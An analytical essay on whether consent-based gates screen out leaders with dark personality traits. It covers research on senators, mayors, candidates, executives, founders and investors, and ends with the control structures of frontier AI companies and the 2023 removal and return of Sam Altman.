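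Such cases prove that people with dark personalities can rise through coalitions, but they don't show how often coalitions stop them. Suppose that 10,000 people try to become national leaders and 1,000 of them are malevolent. If one in 200 of the malevolent people succeeds and one in 50 of the others does, there will be five malevolent leaders and 180 others. Coalitions will have cut the malevolent share from 10% of candidates to under 3% of leaders. Historians will still write many books about those five, but hardly any about the 995 malevolent candidates who failed.

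Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that hindsight may lead historians to notice more signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. They also note that people such as Atatürk and Gorbachev rose within autocratic systems and adopted fairly beneficial policies, so even in a harsh system, not everyone who gains power is cruel.

They suggest comparing any system for choosing leaders with a lottery or inherited power, under which leaders would be as malevolent on average as everyone else. A competitive system can do better or worse. Even one that screens out many dark applicants may do worse than a lottery if dark people are much keener to apply.

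### Senators and their co-sponsors

In *Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate*, ten Brinke, Liu and colleagues (2015) tested whether senators with dark traits had trouble winning their colleagues' support. They studied all 151 people who served in the Senate between January 1989 and December 1998. For each two-year Congress, they randomly chose one video of each senator, 502 in all. Trained assistants coded the first minute of each video. Senators usually begin a speech by formally asking to enter it in the record and briefly describing the bill or issue, so the openings were easy to compare.

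*Study shows virtues, not vices, lead to more effective political leadership* (2016), a release from the University of California, Berkeley, gives examples of the predefined signs of virtues and vices that the assistants looked for. They counted a sympathetic tone as a sign of humanity, and a loud voice without stammering as a sign of courage. They counted a lack of emotional expression, or a smile at someone else's pain, as a sign of psychopathy, first-person pronouns as a sign of narcissism, and an expansive posture as a sign of Machiavellianism.

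Ten Brinke's team measured a senator's influence by the average number of colleagues who signed on to his or her bills as supporters, or co-sponsors. They tried to exclude symbolic bills that nearly everyone signs. According to Scientific American's *Which Leads to Greater Political Power*, senators with more co-sponsors also tended to get more bills passed. The team then examined what happened when a senator became a committee chair.

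Senators who showed more signs of virtue gained influence when they became committee chairs. Those who showed more signs of vice did not, and those who behaved in ways associated with psychopathy gained no influence or even lost some. Colleagues apparently withheld support from some senators even though, as chairs, they could now do more favors in return. Virtues and vices did not differ significantly between the parties.

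Seniority and party control of the Senate largely determine who chairs a committee, and the majority changed from Democratic to Republican after the 1994 election. A senator could therefore become a chair for reasons that had little to do with personality. This strengthens the design because a trait such as charm is less likely to explain both the promotion and the influence.

The personality measure is much weaker. Someone who speaks loudly and never stammers may be an experienced speaker, and someone who shows no emotion while introducing a bill on irrigation may be bored. Pronoun use is a particularly poor sign of narcissism, since Carey and colleagues found almost no connection between the two. The result for psychopathic behavior may therefore mean that senators disliked working with cold colleagues, or only that dull speakers attracted fewer co-sponsors.

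The study also covers only one kind of consent, colleagues' willingness to co-sponsor a senator's bills. All 151 senators had already won office, and a callous senator with few co-sponsors could still keep the seat and win another six-year term. Ten Brinke and colleagues caution that more Machiavellian methods might work better in other periods or settings.

### Mayors and a coin toss

Janezic and Gallego (2020), in *Eliciting preferences for truth-telling in a survey of politicians*, gave 816 Spanish mayors a chance to lie. They asked the mayors how interested they were in a detailed report of the survey's results. At the end, each mayor had to toss a coin in private and would receive the report only if they said it landed heads. Like the coin tosses that Moshagen and colleagues used, this method shows roughly how many people lied but not which ones. Janezic and Gallego found that a large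 proportion had lied. Men and women were equally likely to lie, but mayors from the two major parties lied more than the rest.

Mayors who reported heads were also about 8 percentage points more likely to win re-election. Janezic and Gallego suggest that dishonesty might help politicians survive in office. But the 8-point figure counts mayors who did not run again as having lost. Among the 627 who did run, the difference was about 6 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −2 to 14, so it could easily be due to chance.

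Both figures are useful because they answer different questions. Before voters can reelect a mayor, the mayor has to want another term and usually needs the party's nomination. If liars were more likely to run again, dishonesty could help politicians stay in office even if it didn't win them votes. Party could also explain some of the link, since mayors from the major parties lied more and may have had better chances of reelection anyway. Ruling this out would require comparing mayors of the same party.

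The coin toss also makes any real difference between liars and honest mayors look smaller. If 70 of 100 mayors report heads, about 50 of them really tossed heads and 20 lied, which means that 40% of those who tossed tails were willing to lie. The same share of those who tossed heads, or 20 mayors, should be willing to lie too. The group that reported heads then contains 40 mayors who are willing to lie and 30 who are not, while everyone who reported tails is honest. A gap of 6 points between the two groups would imply a gap of about 10.5 points between liars and honest mayors. A larger sample might find a substantial effect or no effect.

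Lying to receive a survey report is also a very mild offence, since it harms no one, and a mayor might do it out of curiosity. A mayor who would tell this lie would not necessarily betray a political ally, which is the behaviour that coalition-building should screen out.

### Candidates' traits and their votes

Nai (2019), in *The Electoral Success of Angels and Demons*, used expert ratings like those in the study of autocrats to ask whether dark traits help candidates win votes. He covered 122 leading candidates in 55 national elections between June 2016 and March 2018, and 1,022 experts rated the candidates on scales from 0 to 4. His main model adjusted for each candidate's ideology, age, sex and campaign style, whether the candidate already held office, and the number of serious competitors.

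| Trait | Change in vote share for each extra point, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | +4.2 | −0.6 to 8.9 |
| Narcissism | −2.0 | −7.0 to 3.1 |
| Machiavellianism | +0.8 | −4.3 to 6.0 |
| Agreeableness | −0.7 | −5.7 to 4.3 |
| Conscientiousness | +5.7 | 1.2 to 10.1 |
| Extraversion | −4.6 | −8.3 to −0.8 |

Candidates whom experts rated as more psychopathic did somewhat better, but the interval includes zero. The estimate was weaker when Nai measured electoral success in other ways or adjusted for region and economic performance. For the other dark traits, the intervals are wide enough to include both a useful advantage and a serious handicap. The results give no sign that voters screen out psychopathy, though they do not show that voters reward it. Voters did seem to reward conscientiousness, which a callous politician can also have.

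The model may miss part of the effect of dark traits because it controls for how negative a candidate's campaign was and how much it appealed to fear. Candidates who appealed more to fear won more votes, so if callous politicians are readier to frighten people, some of their advantage will appear as an effect of fear. The experts' ratings of psychopathy and Machiavellianism were also highly correlated (0.74), which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two.

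Timing is another difficulty, because Nai contacted the experts a day or two after each election, when they knew who had won. A big victory could make a candidate seem bold and ruthless, or disciplined. Nai found that the links between traits and votes were similar for winners and losers, which eases this concern slightly but does not remove it.

Narcissism seemed to help candidates on the right and hurt those on the left, which fits the idea that some supporters want a boastful champion and others do not. But Nai tested 32 such combinations of a trait with another characteristic in his main analysis. One or two would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone, and he found four.

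The candidates Nai studied had also already passed most stages of political selection. A party had usually chosen them, and they were among the two or three strongest contenders in a national election. If party colleagues had stopped the most treacherous politicians years earlier, Nai's data would not show it.

The German survey in *Who are the ‘dark’ politicians?* covers everyone who stood for a state parliament, even those with no chance of winning. The winners scored 0.13 points lower than the losers on a five-point scale of dark traits, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The difference shrank to 0.03 points after the researchers adjusted for basic traits such as Honesty-Humility and agreeableness. However, a lack of those traits is close to what "dark" means, so the adjustment removes much of the difference that screening would produce. The unadjusted difference is the better test, and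 it slightly supports the idea that politics screens out dark traits.

Even that figure needs caution, because 38% of the candidates in the sample stood for small parties that had no seats, and nearly all of them were bound to lose. The winners may have had lower scores because larger parties attract different people, not because anyone had rejected higher-scoring candidates. Incumbents scored no differently from challengers, but they were less likely to answer the survey.

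### Five questions for judging a gate

Evidence from senators, who know one another well, is more favorable to the idea that coalition-building screens out dark traits than evidence from voters, who mostly see candidates from a distance. This difference would be expected if such screening occurs, but the studies used such different measures that it could be a coincidence. Whether a particular selection process screens out dark traits should depend on how many independent people must consent, whether they can withdraw consent, how long they have observed the candidate, what they select for, and whether the candidate can replace them.

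| Person seeking consent | Who must consent | Can they withdraw? | How long have they observed the person? | What do they select for? | Can the person replace them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would-be chief in a small band | Most adults | Yes, at any time | Most of their lives | Skill and generosity | No |
| US senator seeking co-sponsors | As many colleagues as possible | Yes, by refusing to support the next bill | Often years | Shared aims and reliability | No |
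| Hitler in January 1933 | Hindenburg, on the advice of a few conservatives | Yes, but only for about 18 months | Mostly from a distance | A government that would suppress the left | Yes, soon afterwards |
| Stalin in 1924 | The party's senior leaders | Yes, if they acted together | Years | Help against Trotsky | Increasingly |

Having more people judge a potential leader helps screen out manipulators only if they judge independently and are each right more often than not. If each person has a 60% chance of recognizing a manipulator, a majority will do so about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101. If they all follow the same adviser, who also has a 60% chance, the group's chance stays at 60% regardless of its size. If the manipulator is so charming that each person has only a 40% chance, the majority in a group of 101 will almost always be wrong.

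People who cannot withdraw their consent to a leader have to guess once, in advance, how that leader will behave. A party that can remove its leader at any time can correct a mistake as soon as enough members agree it was one, while voters who elect a president for a fixed term may have to wait years. The formal right to remove a leader is also of little use if exercising it is dangerous, or if nobody can find out how many others would join in. Secret ballots help because each person can act without knowing what the others will do.

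Charm has time to wear off when people observe a candidate for years, but they may see only part of the candidate's behavior. Someone can behave impeccably toward superiors for twenty years while bullying everyone below. The people choosing a leader will therefore be better informed if they include former subordinates, defeated rivals and abandoned allies, rather than only patrons.

People who know exactly what a candidate is like may still support them to get something they want. Zinoviev and Kamenev backed Stalin because they wanted an ally against Trotsky, and a voter may want lower taxes. Dark traits will count against a candidate only if the people choosing expect to suffer from them. The traits are more likely to count when the leader will have power over those people too, and when a decent candidate offers the same benefits.

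A leader who can replace his supporters can undo all the other safeguards. If he appoints the people who could dismiss him, he will eventually answer to people he chose. The leaders of the Communist Party could still have removed Stalin in 1924, but ten years later he had promoted most of the officials whose votes they would have needed. A leader who can rely on oil money, mercenaries or machines instead of supporters doesn't need anyone's consent.

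## What screens executives and founders

A person can reach the top of a company by being hired as its chief executive or by founding it. Candidates are screened on both routes, but by different people. The table applies the previous section's five questions about politics to companies.

| Person seeking consent | Who must consent | Can they withdraw? | How long have they observed the person? | What do they select for? | Can the person replace them? |
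|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager seeking promotion | One or two superiors | Yes | Often years, but only from above | Results that help the superior | No |
| Candidate for chief executive | The board or the company's main owner | Yes, by dismissal | Years for insiders, a few interviews for outsiders | Ability and interpersonal skill | No |
| Sitting chief executive | A majority of the board | Yes | At a few meetings a year | Company results | Partly, by influencing who joins the board |
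| Founder working with co-founders | Each co-founder | Yes, by leaving | Every working day | A successful company and a tolerable partner | Yes, at a cost |
| Founder raising money | At least one investor | Yes, by refusing more money or using board votes | Weeks or months before investing | Very large returns | Yes, if other investors are interested |
| Founder with most of the votes | Nobody | No, though other owners can sell their shares | Often years | A rising share price | Yes |

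### Promotion by superiors

Some managers recognize an employee's ruthlessness and value it. Mercadante and colleagues (2026) studied why, in research with more than 1,200 participants. In one study, managers rated the dark traits of their favorite and least favorite subordinates. Managers evaluated subordinates with dark traits more positively partly because they wanted to achieve agentic goals, such as status and power, and saw these subordinates as useful for achieving them. Dominance-oriented managers were especially likely to favor such subordinates. UBC's *Why ruthless characters rise at work and why some managers choose them* (2026) adds that these choices can backfire in the long run.

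Dominance here means seeking status through force or intimidation rather than by earning respect. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dominant Leaders are Bad for Groups. Why Do They Succeed?*, dominant people tend to score high on the dark triad. Managers with dark traits may therefore be more willing than others to favor subordinates who share them. But they may not promote those subordinates, because a manager who relies on a ruthless deputy might prefer to keep him where he is.

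The evidence on actual appointments is better for narcissism. Junge and colleagues applied their LinkedIn measure to 4,396 executives who joined the top management teams of large American companies between 2015 and 2019. When a chief executive scored one standard deviation higher in narcissism, the new executives scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on average. Junge and colleagues suggest that narcissists tolerate each other well, at least at first, and that a narcissistic chief executive wants colleagues whose achievements reflect well on him.

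An effect of this size would not fill a company with narcissists. A chief executive whose narcissism is two standard deviations above average would tend to hire people 0.36 standard deviations above average. If one of those people took over and hired in the same way, the next group would average about 0.06 above. The true effect could also be smaller. Junge and colleagues collected the profiles in 2022, and executives who had worked together for years may have come to present themselves in similar ways.

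Chief executives who were more narcissistic also lost more of their top team. Teams had about five executives and lost an average of 0.78 a year. A chief executive one standard deviation more narcissistic had about 8% more departures, or roughly one extra every 17 years. The link appeared only when the rest of the team was low in narcissism. Highly narcissistic teams lost people at a high rate regardless of how narcissistic their chief executive was.

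Junge and colleagues could not distinguish dismissals from resignations. The executives who left were not clearly more or less narcissistic than those who stayed, so there is no sign that narcissistic chief executives drove out only their modest colleagues. But each departure gives the chief executive another chance to influence who joins the team.

### What boards look for in a chief executive

In *Are CEOs Different?* (2017), Steven Kaplan and Morten Sorensen compared how candidates for senior jobs were graded with who got the job. They used more than 2,600 assessments by ghSMART, a consulting firm that companies and investors pay at least $20,000 per candidate. An interviewer spends four hours asking the candidate for examples of what they did at every stage of life from childhood onward, then writes a report of 20 to 40 pages and grades 30 characteristics.

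The 30 grades tend to rise and fall together, so Kaplan and Sorensen reduced them to four factors. The first is general ability. The second contrasts interpersonal skill (respect for others, listening, teamwork and openness to criticism) with execution (aggressiveness, speed and holding people accountable). The third contrasts charisma with analytical skill, and the fourth contrasts strategic thinking with attention to detail.

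Candidates for chief executive were about 25% more likely to get the job if they were one standard deviation higher in general ability, and about 18% more likely if they were one standard deviation closer to the interpersonal end of the second factor. The preference for interpersonal candidates should count against callous ones, if interviewers can recognize them. In Babiak's sample, colleagues rated managers with more psychopathic traits much worse as team players.

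Earlier steps in a career seem to favor forceful people. Candidates for chief executive were more execution-oriented and more charismatic than candidates for other jobs. Among people whom ghSMART had assessed for other jobs, those with more of both qualities were more likely to become chief executives later, usually without the firm's involvement. Boards therefore seem to choose the more agreeable people from an unusually forceful group, and the person they appoint could still be more aggressive than the average senior manager.

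Kaplan and Sorensen (2021) suggest that boards give interpersonal skill too much weight, because their earlier study with Mark Klebanov found that execution was more closely related to a chief executive's success. That conclusion depends on what counts as success. A board that accepts slightly worse performance to avoid hiring a bully may be making a mistake from the shareholders' point of view but not from the employees'.

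The general ability factor contains little information about integrity. Of the 30 characteristics, integrity had the weakest link with it (0.29, compared with 0.74 for being proactive). If these figures work like correlations, general ability shares about 8% of its variation with integrity and 55% with being proactive. Integrity is hard to grade from an interview, since few candidates will volunteer an example of their own dishonesty, and this may partly explain the weak link.

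Interpersonal skill is also easier to fake than results. Kaplan and Sorensen argue that long interviews about specific past behavior are hard to manipulate, and the grades did predict later careers. But a candidate can describe a conflict with a subordinate without the subordinate there to correct the story. Two ghSMART executives have used the hiring results to advise job seekers to work hard at presenting themselves as likeable, something a manipulative candidate could do very well.

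*Have CEOs Changed?* (Decressin, Kaplan and Sorensen, 2024) uses a larger set of the firm's assessments, spanning two decades, to compare hired and rejected candidates for chief executive. Of the 1,299 candidates, 645 got the job. Those hired were more interpersonal and more charismatic than those rejected. Charisma in these data means enthusiasm, persuasiveness and aggressiveness. This is close to extraversion, which explains why groups tend to choose narcissists as leaders. A preference for charisma could therefore let in some of the narcissists whom a preference for good listeners would keep out.

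Hired chief executives have become less charismatic. Before 2009, their average charisma was 0.45 standard deviations above the average for all candidates in the sample, including those for lower jobs. From 2009 onward, it was 0.14 above. Charisma fell by nearly as much among everyone considered for chief executive, so the change probably began with who got onto the shortlist.

None of these assessments measured dark traits directly, and the sample is not typical of large public companies. More than half of the assessments of chief executives took place because a private equity firm was considering buying the company, and the firm often had to decide whether to keep the current chief executive. A buyer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars may investigate more carefully than an ordinary board.

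### Dismissal by the board

Boards seldom dismiss chief executives, although they can usually do so at any time and a dozen directors can coordinate more easily than a large parliamentary party. Lucian Taylor (2010), in *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, found that large American companies fired about 2% of their chief executives each year from 1970 to 2006. At that rate, a chief executive would have about an 18% chance of being fired over ten years.

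A low rate could mean that boards choose well, but directors have limited information. They see the chief executive at scheduled meetings and learn about the company mostly from him or his staff. The employees who see his worst behavior rarely speak to the board, and have reason to fear the consequences if they do. Directors can see the company's results much more easily than his behavior, so a callous chief executive whose company is doing well is probably less likely to be fired than a considerate one whose company is doing badly.

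Chief executives can also influence who sits on the board. Zhu and Chen, cited by Junge and colleagues, found that chief executives prefer new directors whose narcissism is similar to their own. A narcissist who gets such directors appointed will answer to people who may find his behavior normal. Shareholders elect directors, but at most public companies they vote on a list the existing board nominated.

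### Co-founders

Founders don't have to win promotion, but most technology founders start with partners, who see far more of them than a board sees of a hired executive. In *The dynamics of narcissism in founding teams*, Lang, Berg and colleagues (2025) followed 911 American technology companies founded in 2010, each with at least two founders, for up to ten years. Over the decade, 995 founders left, and 63% of the companies lost at least one founder while others stayed.

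The team scored founders with Junge and colleagues' LinkedIn measure, on which fuller profiles score higher. To check the measure, they asked founders to complete a four-item narcissism questionnaire, and 124 did. The two scores had a correlation of 0.33, so they share about 11% of their variation. The measure also had a correlation of 0.29 with narcissistic language in 101 founders' Twitter posts.

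Teams with higher average narcissism lost more founders. An increase of one standard deviation in the average went with 18% more departures. The same increase went with about 29% more departures when the founders had similar scores, but only about 7% more, which was not statistically significant, when their scores differed widely. Lang and colleagues think that a narcissist and a modest partner can easily divide the work, with one speaking to investors and the other running operations, while several narcissists compete for the same role.

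In teams with high average narcissism, the more narcissistic founders were more likely to leave. In teams where narcissism varied widely, the less narcissistic founders were less likely to leave, but the variation made no difference to the more narcissistic ones. Other narcissists therefore seem to make a narcissist's position difficult, while modest co-founders tend to stay with a narcissistic partner and do not seem to screen out narcissists much.

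Companies grew more slowly in the year after a founder left, however narcissistic the founder was. Three years later, growth was still slower at companies that had lost a less narcissistic founder, but not at those that had lost a more narcissistic one. Even if a narcissistic founder's departure helped the company, it may not have kept him out of power, because he could start another company and choose new partners.

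The measure could have produced some of these results. Lang and colleagues seem to have given each founder a single score instead of a new one each year. If they took the score from a profile written after a founder had left, that founder would probably have more jobs to list than one who had stayed, and so would look more narcissistic. Teams that lost people would then appear to have been more narcissistic all along. Scores from profiles saved in 2010 would avoid this problem.

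Brownell (2026) studied burnout and survival in 52 new venture teams. Teams with more narcissistic founders were more likely to survive, partly because they suffered less burnout, while founders' psychopathy reduced the chance of survival. Burnout was lowest at moderate levels of Machiavellianism. The narcissism result seems to conflict with Lang's, but one confident founder may keep a team going through setbacks even if three would drive each other away. With only 52 teams, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed weaker effects.

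If the result for psychopathy is right, it is the clearest sign that founders are screened during their careers, because a company may fail when its small team breaks up.

### Investors

Venture capitalists study founders closely before they invest. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues surveyed 885 venture capitalists for *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2020). Of these, 95% called the management team an important factor in choosing investments, and 47% called it the most important. Among the qualities they wanted in a team, they mentioned ability most often. Others were industry experience, passion, entrepreneurial experience and teamwork. The average firm spent 118 hours investigating a company and called ten references.

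An investor could learn a lot from ten references if they include former subordinates and partners who left on bad terms, but will learn less if the founder suggested most of the names or if competition for the deal leaves little time for calls. Selecting for passion is also risky, since a narcissist can talk about his own vision with complete conviction.

Narcissism seems to help with raising money. Gruda and colleagues (2021) inferred leaders' narcissism from Twitter and linked it to greater success in corporate fundraising. Lang and colleagues cite research by Anglin and others in which narcissism also helped, though very high levels could do harm. The 33 founders in Kaplan and Sorensen's data scored extremely high on charisma, but investors had probably already backed many of them, so their scores may reflect investors' preferences as much as the traits of founders in general.

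Investors can also have a financial reason to accept a ruthless founder. Suppose a fund can invest $5 million in one of two companies. One has a scrupulous founder and a 2% chance of returning $500 million. The other has a founder who ignores rules that slow his competitors, which raises the chance to 3%. If both companies return nothing when they fail, the expected returns are $10 million and $15 million. The fund does better with the second founder even if he is far more likely to cheat his customers, because it cannot lose more than $5 million and the customers bear the rest of the harm. Investors have a reason to choose the scrupulous founder if they fear for their reputation or think a founder who cheats customers will cheat them too.

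Investors can correct a mistake more easily than voters can. They usually provide money in stages, can refuse the next stage, and often get seats on the board. In *The Founder's Dilemma*, Noam Wasserman (2008) examined 212 American startups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their companies were three years old, and fewer than a quarter led their companies to a stock market listing. Four out of five founders who gave up the job did so under pressure.

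This is a much higher rate of removal than hired chief executives face, but it does not necessarily screen out dark traits. Investors often replace a founder because the company has outgrown the founder's management skills. A narcissist might resist that argument more than a modest engineer would. If 10% of founders were highly narcissistic and 75% of them kept their jobs, compared with 50% of other founders, narcissists would make up 14% of the founders still in charge. If only 25% of the narcissists kept their jobs, their share would be 5%.

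### Staff and customers

Employees see how a founder behaves when no investors are present, and they can resign. But startups commonly pay staff partly in stock options earned over about four years, so anyone who leaves early gives up some of them. Employees also resign individually, and the founder can replace them with people who know nothing about what happened.

Employees' knowledge of a problem may do little to help customers and investors, as happened at Theranos, a blood-testing company. Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz, two young employees, resigned in 2014 because they believed the company's tests were unreliable. The company's secrecy made it hard for customers and investors to learn of the problem. The pharmacy chain Walgreens continued to offer the tests until 2016. In 2022 a jury convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

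Customers can stop buying at any time, but they mostly judge the product. Someone who likes a phone or a taxi app has little reason to investigate how its maker treats staff. So customers are more likely to screen out incompetence than callousness, unless the callousness affects them or becomes a public scandal.

### How founder control removes a gate

A founder who sells shares to raise money normally loses votes along with ownership. A dual-class structure prevents this by giving the founder's shares more votes than other people's. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, of which the founder owns 15 million. With one vote per share, he has 15% of the votes, and the other owners can elect directors who will dismiss him. If each of his shares has ten votes, he has 150 million votes to their 85 million, or 64%, which is enough to elect every director under ordinary majority voting.

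If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, he needs just over 9% of the shares to hold a majority of the votes, or just under 5% if his carry twenty. Companies can also issue shares with no votes, which lets them raise money or pay staff without reducing the founder's voting power. The founder's special shares usually turn into ordinary ones if he sells them, so a dissatisfied investor cannot gain control by gradually buying them.

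Founders can also get similar power through agreements that let them vote other shareholders' shares, or through a company charter that lets them appoint most of the board. Either way, the directors who are supposed to supervise the founder owe their seats to him. They still have legal duties to the company and its other owners, who can sue if the founder enriches himself at their expense. A court may stop an unfair deal, but it will not usually remove a founder for being reckless or cruel.

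Investors agree to terms that keep a founder in control when they badly want to own part of the company, which is most likely when it is already succeeding. They therefore tend to lose the power to refuse him money or remove him just as his decisions begin to affect many more people. They may reasonably think his record justifies this, and control can protect a good long-term plan from impatient shareholders. But their knowledge of him comes mostly from years when they still had that power, and he may behave differently once they lose it.

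Some companies limit founder control with a sunset clause, which turns the founder's extra-vote shares into ordinary ones after a fixed number of years or when the founder leaves or dies. Only the fixed time limit gives other shareholders back the power to remove a founder who wants to stay, because the founder otherwise decides when to leave.

A founder who controls most of the votes may still need other people's money. In 2019 the office-rental company WeWork tried to sell shares to the public while its founder, Adam Neumann, held a majority of the votes. Investors objected to the company's losses and to Neumann's power, and WeWork withdrew the sale. Neumann could in principle have replaced the directors who wanted him out, but the company was running short of cash, and that September he resigned as chief executive and gave up his majority. A founder does not face that pressure if the company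 earns enough to fund itself or if investors compete to give it money.

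## The people who control frontier AI companies

Investors have competed to fund frontier AI companies even where they get almost no power over the people in charge. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The buyers cannot outvote Anthropic's seven founders.

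Most heads of the leading AI developers founded or co-founded their companies, and none needed the broad support that a politician in a democracy needs. They differ mainly in who could remove them now.

### Who can remove the head of each company

Nobody can outvote Elon Musk at SpaceX, the rocket company that bought his AI developer, xAI, in February 2026. According to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026), Musk held 93.6% of the shares with ten votes each and 12.3% of the shares with one vote, which gave him 85.1% of all votes. SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026. The new shares amounted to about 5% of the company and carried one vote each, so they would have reduced his share of the votes only to about 84%.

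Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta through the same kind of shares. For years, shareholder activists raised concerns about children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company resisted them and they could not outvote Zuckerberg. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

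Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. If they agree, they can replace the board and through it the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but neither can do so alone. Pichai joined Google in 2004 and became chief executive of Google in 2015 and of Alphabet in 2019. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, reports to him.

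Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund. He held about 84% of the company in 2024, so no other owner could have removed him. The Chinese government, however, can restrain founders. In November 2020, regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from listing its shares, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized financial regulation in a speech. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023.

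Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. The founders direct a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, although they own about 13% of the company. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, therefore need the support of two of the other five founders to decide how it votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors.

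The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to persuade its four directors to do so or replace them with people who would. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier calls choosing five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders helped choose the first trustees. Anthropic also uses an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and corporate governance committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

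A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of OpenAI's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Foundation owns 26% of the business, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety standards. No founder holds a majority of the votes. Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly took no shares when the company reorganized in October 2025, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

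These powers are substantial on paper, but many of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, so they would have to overrule a company they help run. Stokel-Walker reports, however, that Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board, and that Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Altman or someone designated in his place ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

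OpenAI may also become a public company. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but Altman later ruled out listing that year (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). Its president, Greg Brockman, has said it could be ready to list in 2027 (Perez, 2026, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*).

### Governments that could take over

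A government could override any of these arrangements, and the heads of the two most relevant governments did have to go through political selection. Donald Trump won his party's primaries and then the presidential elections of 2016 and 2024. Xi Jinping spent decades in party and regional posts before the Chinese Communist Party's senior leaders made him general secretary in 2012. Xi needed the support of far fewer people than Trump did, and he has since promoted many of the officials whose support would be needed to remove him.

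American presidents also have to deal with courts. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of the company's models. Anthropic had refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. A federal court ruled in August that the declaration was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's investor summary, *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

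Governments can also gain influence by agreement. In June 2026, OpenAI was discussing with the Trump administration whether the government might buy a stake in the company, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*.

The table applies the five questions about gates to the people who run these companies and governments.

| Leader | Who must consent? | Can they withdraw? | How long have they observed him? | What do they select for? | Can he replace them? |
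|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | A majority of directors, whom the Foundation appoints | Yes, at any time | About three years or less for most | A public mission and a successful business | Not alone |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A majority of directors, most of whom the trust elects | Yes, at any time | Founders for many years, most others for less | A public mission and a successful business | Not alone, though founders helped choose the first trustees |
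| Sundar Pichai, Google | The board, and behind it Page and Brin | Yes | More than 20 years for Page and Brin | Company results and the founders' trust | No |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No other owner | No, though they can sell their shares | More than 20 years for some | A rising share price | Yes, he can replace the directors |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | No other owner | No, though they can sell their shares | More than 20 years for some | A rising share price | Yes, he can replace the directors |
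| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | No other owner in 2024, but the government must tolerate him | The government can | Mostly from a distance | Technical progress and political obedience | No |
| US president | Party voters, then the national electorate | At the next election, or through Congress by impeachment | Often years, mostly from a distance | Policy, party and perceived ability | No |
| China's leader | The party's senior leaders | Yes, if they act together | Often decades | Political goals and their own positions | Largely |

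Either political route can produce a leader with dark traits. American presidents as a group scored well above the public on estimated narcissism, and Stalin rose through a party whose leaders knew him well. But a president who loses an election has to leave, whereas Musk and Zuckerberg can keep their positions as long as they keep their voting shares. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a few appointed people would have to remove a chief executive who has the support of his staff and investors, as OpenAI's directors tried to do in 2023.

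### The firing of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the directors had no legal duty to increase investors' profits, an arrangement Altman had helped design. The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had made their job harder, but they gave no examples. Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned the same day.

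The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but the company depended on people who objected. Microsoft, its largest investor, announced it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI team. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The threat was believable because Microsoft had promised all of them jobs. Sutskever also signed and wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the firing.

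Investors, including venture capital firms, also pressed the board to bring Altman back. Many employees had a financial interest in the outcome because they had been about to sell some of their equity in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The buyers were unlikely to pay that much for a company whose staff were leaving.

The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. During the crisis, Amodei turned down a proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). On November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him.

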